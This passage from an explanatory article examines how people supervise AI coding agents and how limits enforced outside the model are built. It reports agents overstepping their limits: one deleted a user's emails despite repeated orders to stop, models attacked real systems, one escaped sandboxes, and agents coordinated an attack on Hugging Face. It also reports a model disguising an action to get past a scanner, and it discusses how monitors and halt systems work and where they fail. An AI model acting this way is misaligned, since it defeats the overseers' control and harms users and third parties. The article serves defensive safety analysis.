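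Many user interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). When Claude stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of its stops were to ask for approval or confirmation. A harness that forces the agent to continue would override many of these stops.

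The independent data from Baumann and colleagues runs to September 2026 and gives a somewhat different picture of Claude Code.

| Measure | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | about 45 seconds | about 20 seconds |
| 99.9th-percentile turn | over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% |
| Turns in which Claude asks for clarification | more than users interrupt | about 3% |

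The two sources cover different users and dates, and they may define questions differently. The developers in SWE-chat work in public and chose to log their sessions, so they may not be typical. Baumann and colleagues also counted corrections, rejections and reports of failure after a turn had ended. These followed about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as many as the interruptions. Most of the visible supervision therefore came after the agent had acted, when developers could still improve the code but could no longer prevent a harmful command.

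Less is known about agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic examined about a million individual tool calls and estimated that 73% involved a person in some way and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude judged each call from its context and sometimes identified a human where there was none, so the 73% figure is an upper bound. However, Anthropic cannot see whether customers review the work later.

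OpenAI reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. This figure indicates how much work people delegate but doesn't measure how closely they supervise it.

### What an approval or interruption means

Usage logs don't show whether someone read a command before approving it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. People probably overstate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

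Fewer interruptions are just as hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help or because they had stopped watching. Now that auto mode is the default, a rise in automatic approval may also reflect Anthropic's choice of settings rather than greater trust. To measure attention directly, researchers need something like the planted command in the tester study.

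McAteer predicts that future harnesses will be designed around human attention rather than around the model. Developers already find that attention scarce. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Most wanted the agent to check in only at certain points, such as before changes to critical or security-sensitive code (65%) or when instructions were ambiguous (57%). In a smaller survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones.

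No single setting is likely to suit everyone. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the kind of work explained only 2%. Individual users also vary their approach. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually keeps three or four sessions running in auto mode and checks in when needed. When Claude reviews other people's code for him, he switches back to interactive mode and reads each review himself.

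## What incidents show about control outside the model

A user who checks on an agent only occasionally has to rely on limits set in advance. Some limits are instructions, such as "ask me before you delete anything". An instruction works only if it is still in the context window when it matters and the model follows it. Software enforces other limits. For example, a sandbox without a network connection stops an agent from sending out a file, whatever the model writes.

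In the minimal loop, an instruction enters the history on line 2. An enforced limit takes effect when line 13 runs a tool call, or outside the loop, in the operating system, the network or the service that receives the request. A limit is enforced only if the agent cannot change it. If the agent can use its shell to edit the file that lists forbidden commands, the list works only as long as the agent does not edit it.

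### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent running in OpenClaw access to her email. Willison quotes her instruction to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. A screenshot shows her asking what it was doing and then telling it three times in three minutes to stop, while it kept issuing commands. Fortune (2026) quotes her saying she had to "RUN" to the computer it was running on.

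The screenshot is good evidence that the agent continued after Yue told it to stop. It is less clear how much it deleted. Fortune reports that it deleted the entire inbox, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only a reported attempt to delete emails. The explanation also comes from Yue, who wrote that her large inbox triggered compaction, which removed her original instruction. That is plausible, since Anthropic warns that compaction can lose early instructions, but only the compacted history could confirm it.

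By this account, the only limit was an instruction, and the harness removed it during compaction. Yue's orders to stop were also instructions. The model may have ignored them, or it may not have received them in time, because some harnesses hold new messages until the model finishes its turn. A minimal loop without compaction would have kept the original instruction, but the run would have ended when the context window was full.

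The same workflow had worked for weeks on Yue's small test inbox. If compaction was the cause, that inbox was too small to reveal the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, although training improved this. Good behavior on short runs is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow an instruction on long ones.

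The harness could have sent the instruction again with every request, but the model would still have had to follow it. An enforced version would put a check like this before line 13:

```
if call.name == "delete_email" and not user_approved(call):
    history.append("Blocked: the user has not approved this deletion.")
    continue
```

The approval has to come from a record the agent cannot write to. The check also covers only one tool, and an agent with a shell and the account's password could delete emails in other ways. A credential that permits reading but not deleting would be stronger, because the email provider would refuse every deletion. But Yue would then have had to delete the emails herself or grant more access later.

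### Tests wrongly connected to the internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

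These tests had neither kind of limit. The prompts described the internet as unavailable but didn't forbid using it, and they didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The test environment should have been isolated from the internet but wasn't. As is standard for such tests, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Nothing outside the model stopped the runs, which lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

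Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth. It restarted the models from points in the original trajectories, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether they would behave differently.

| Model | What the model wrote about its surroundings | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | It usually continued despite clearer signs that they were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
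| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed that no one had authorized the attack |
| Internal research model | They were a replica of the internet, and later that they were real | It continued in most reruns, although it had stopped in the original run |

Telling a model more about what it may do can therefore help a lot or very little, depending on the model. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

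In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is far too high for a developer to rely on the model alone. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems.

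Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original conduct. Its new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught it, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This supports the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the auto mode classifier, since an outside check is less independent if it relies on the model's own account.

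### Agents that worked around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of less serious conduct. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data that required a token or a fee, and it got past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Of the other two, one involved using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and the other involved submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal impact.

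The web tool's limit was enforced, but it did not cover every way of reaching a page. No software prevented the form submission, so the outcome depended on the model's judgment. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the need to anticipate each workaround, but it isn't an option for people whose agents need the web.

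OpenAI had seen similar persistence by July 2026, when it described an internal model designed to work for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model was instructed to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, and earlier models had stopped at that point, but after about an hour this model found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its results.

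The instructions and the sandbox both failed to limit the model here. The model received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, and the sandbox had a flaw that only a more persistent model found. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Restoring an agent's files from a checkpoint doesn't retract what the agent has published.

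In another case, a scanner blocked an action and the model disguised its next attempt so the scanner would not detect it. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because a sequence can look unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. It added a monitor that reads the entire trajectory and can pause the session until the user reviews it.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the developers had built the safeguards in response to the same kinds of failure, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect new kinds.

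### Isolation has to be tested

A sandbox may also fail to separate agents from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be fully isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared service for installing software packages, which was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

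The permissions agents needed to install packages were enough to send messages, so a review of each agent's permissions could have found nothing unusual. To find the problem beforehand, someone would have had to run two agents and try to pass a message between them.

Anthropic's later search of its recent internal evaluations, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), supports the same point. In runs that used its sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to access. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

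### OpenAI's central halt

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent got past the network filter of a training sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first question got through. An employee acknowledged the alert three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run but didn't, so employees ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

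Here, the monitoring worked, but the network limit and the automatic stop failed. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, it also abandoned the escaped model's training run and planned a new one with further alignment improvements.

Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, lists this among its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's strongest models also continually test the containment. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to the Japanese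 news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that stops such jobs, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitor sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. The check works roughly like this:

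```
permission = control_room.lookup(job_id)    # may be up to 35 seconds old
if permission == "allowed":
    return model(history, tools)
return "refused"                            # job stopped, or no answer
```

The software keeps a temporary copy of each permission, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until service returns. This rule covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

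In the minimal loop, the halt would act at line 5, where the program calls the model. Because the check runs alongside the model, an agent could not avoid it by rewriting its own harness. But refusing further model output does not end a command the agent has already started, so the sandbox also needs a way to kill running programs.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the job. If a monitor had ordered a halt at the first alert on September 20, the agent would have been online for less than 13 minutes instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and detection would have taken nearly all of that shorter time. Refusing requests when Control Room fails also doesn't help if a monitor misses the problem and never orders a halt.

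Such a halt depends on controlling the computers that run the model. OpenAI can require permission for every research job, but it could not do so for a copy of a model on someone else's machines. Stan cites experts who doubt that a single switch would be enough for large models, which run across many data centers that a company may not fully control.

### Can the rest of the harness shrink?

These incidents bear on Shaket's argument that enforced limits must stay even as models take over the parts of a harness that supply ability. The article, subtitled "Why better models need stronger harnesses", begins with the attack on Hugging Face. Skill doesn't give a model knowledge of what its owner has permitted. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but mistakenly treated it as part of the exercise. Greater ability can also make a weak limit more dangerous. OpenAI's persistent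 model, for example, found a flaw that earlier models had missed.

A harness also extends what an agent can do, because it supplies tools, network access and credentials and keeps the agent running long enough to use them. Compaction let Yue's agent continue through a large inbox but apparently removed the instruction that limited the agent. The prompt to continue led GPT-6 Astra past a CAPTCHA but also made it harder to control. A larger harness therefore doesn't necessarily provide more control.

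This objection weakens any general claim that capable models need more harness, but it also suggests a way to limit those models. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to the incidents partly by removing internet access, and a developer can similarly leave out any tool or credential the task doesn't require. In this respect, a minimal loop with few tools can be safer than a full harness, unless one of those tools is a shell with access to everything on the user's computer.

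Removing internet access also carries a risk. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an "offline world" for training. Anthropic's internal research model had wrongly concluded that the real internet was a replica. Models trained mostly in replicas would usually be right to conclude this during training, which may make them more likely to make the same mistake after release. No evidence yet shows whether this happens.

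The other objection is that a capable agent may get past limits designed for a weaker one. This has already happened, and OpenAI's tests suggest it could happen again. When its strongest models tested the new containment, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

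Persistence makes this worse because it gives an agent more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the auto mode classifier, the miss rate given earlier, an agent that kept trying would succeed 43% of the time before three refusals in a row stopped the run. Stopping at the first refusal would reduce this to 17%. Anthropic's classifier for internal tests ends the task the first time it detects an attempt to escape, blocking the action and alerting a person.

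Ending a run at the first refusal would be hard to do in ordinary work. Even with auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the rule would end 87% of harmless 500-action runs if the errors were independent. A developer can reserve this rule for signs of an escape and let the agent try again after other refusals.

The second objection therefore doesn't justify removing enforced limits, but it shows that keeping them unchanged is not enough. When a new model arrives, developers can test whether it still needs a planner or a reminder. They also need to test whether the sandbox can be escaped, preferably with a model at least as capable as the one they want to contain. Anthropic adds that Claude should behave properly even when other protections fail, so training the model remains necessary.

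### Why incidents give no failure rates

These cases don't show how often an instruction or an enforced limit fails. A sandbox that blocks an action rarely makes the news, and the public learned of the deleted inbox only because Yue posted about it. Companies also find more incidents when they search more thoroughly. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and the company found the fourth incident only when it checked them.

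Even a very large search doesn't provide a usable failure rate. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Its broader search covered about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second figure is lower mainly because the broader search included many runs that offered no comparable opportunity to attack a real system. To calculate a failure rate, Anthropic would need to know how many runs offered one.

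The missing rates matter for deciding whether to continue developing a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that AI is hard to assess as rigorously. Containment tests can provide better numbers than incidents because the testers can count both the attempts and the escapes. But the results apply only to the models and methods they tried, and a more capable model may find a way out that they missed.
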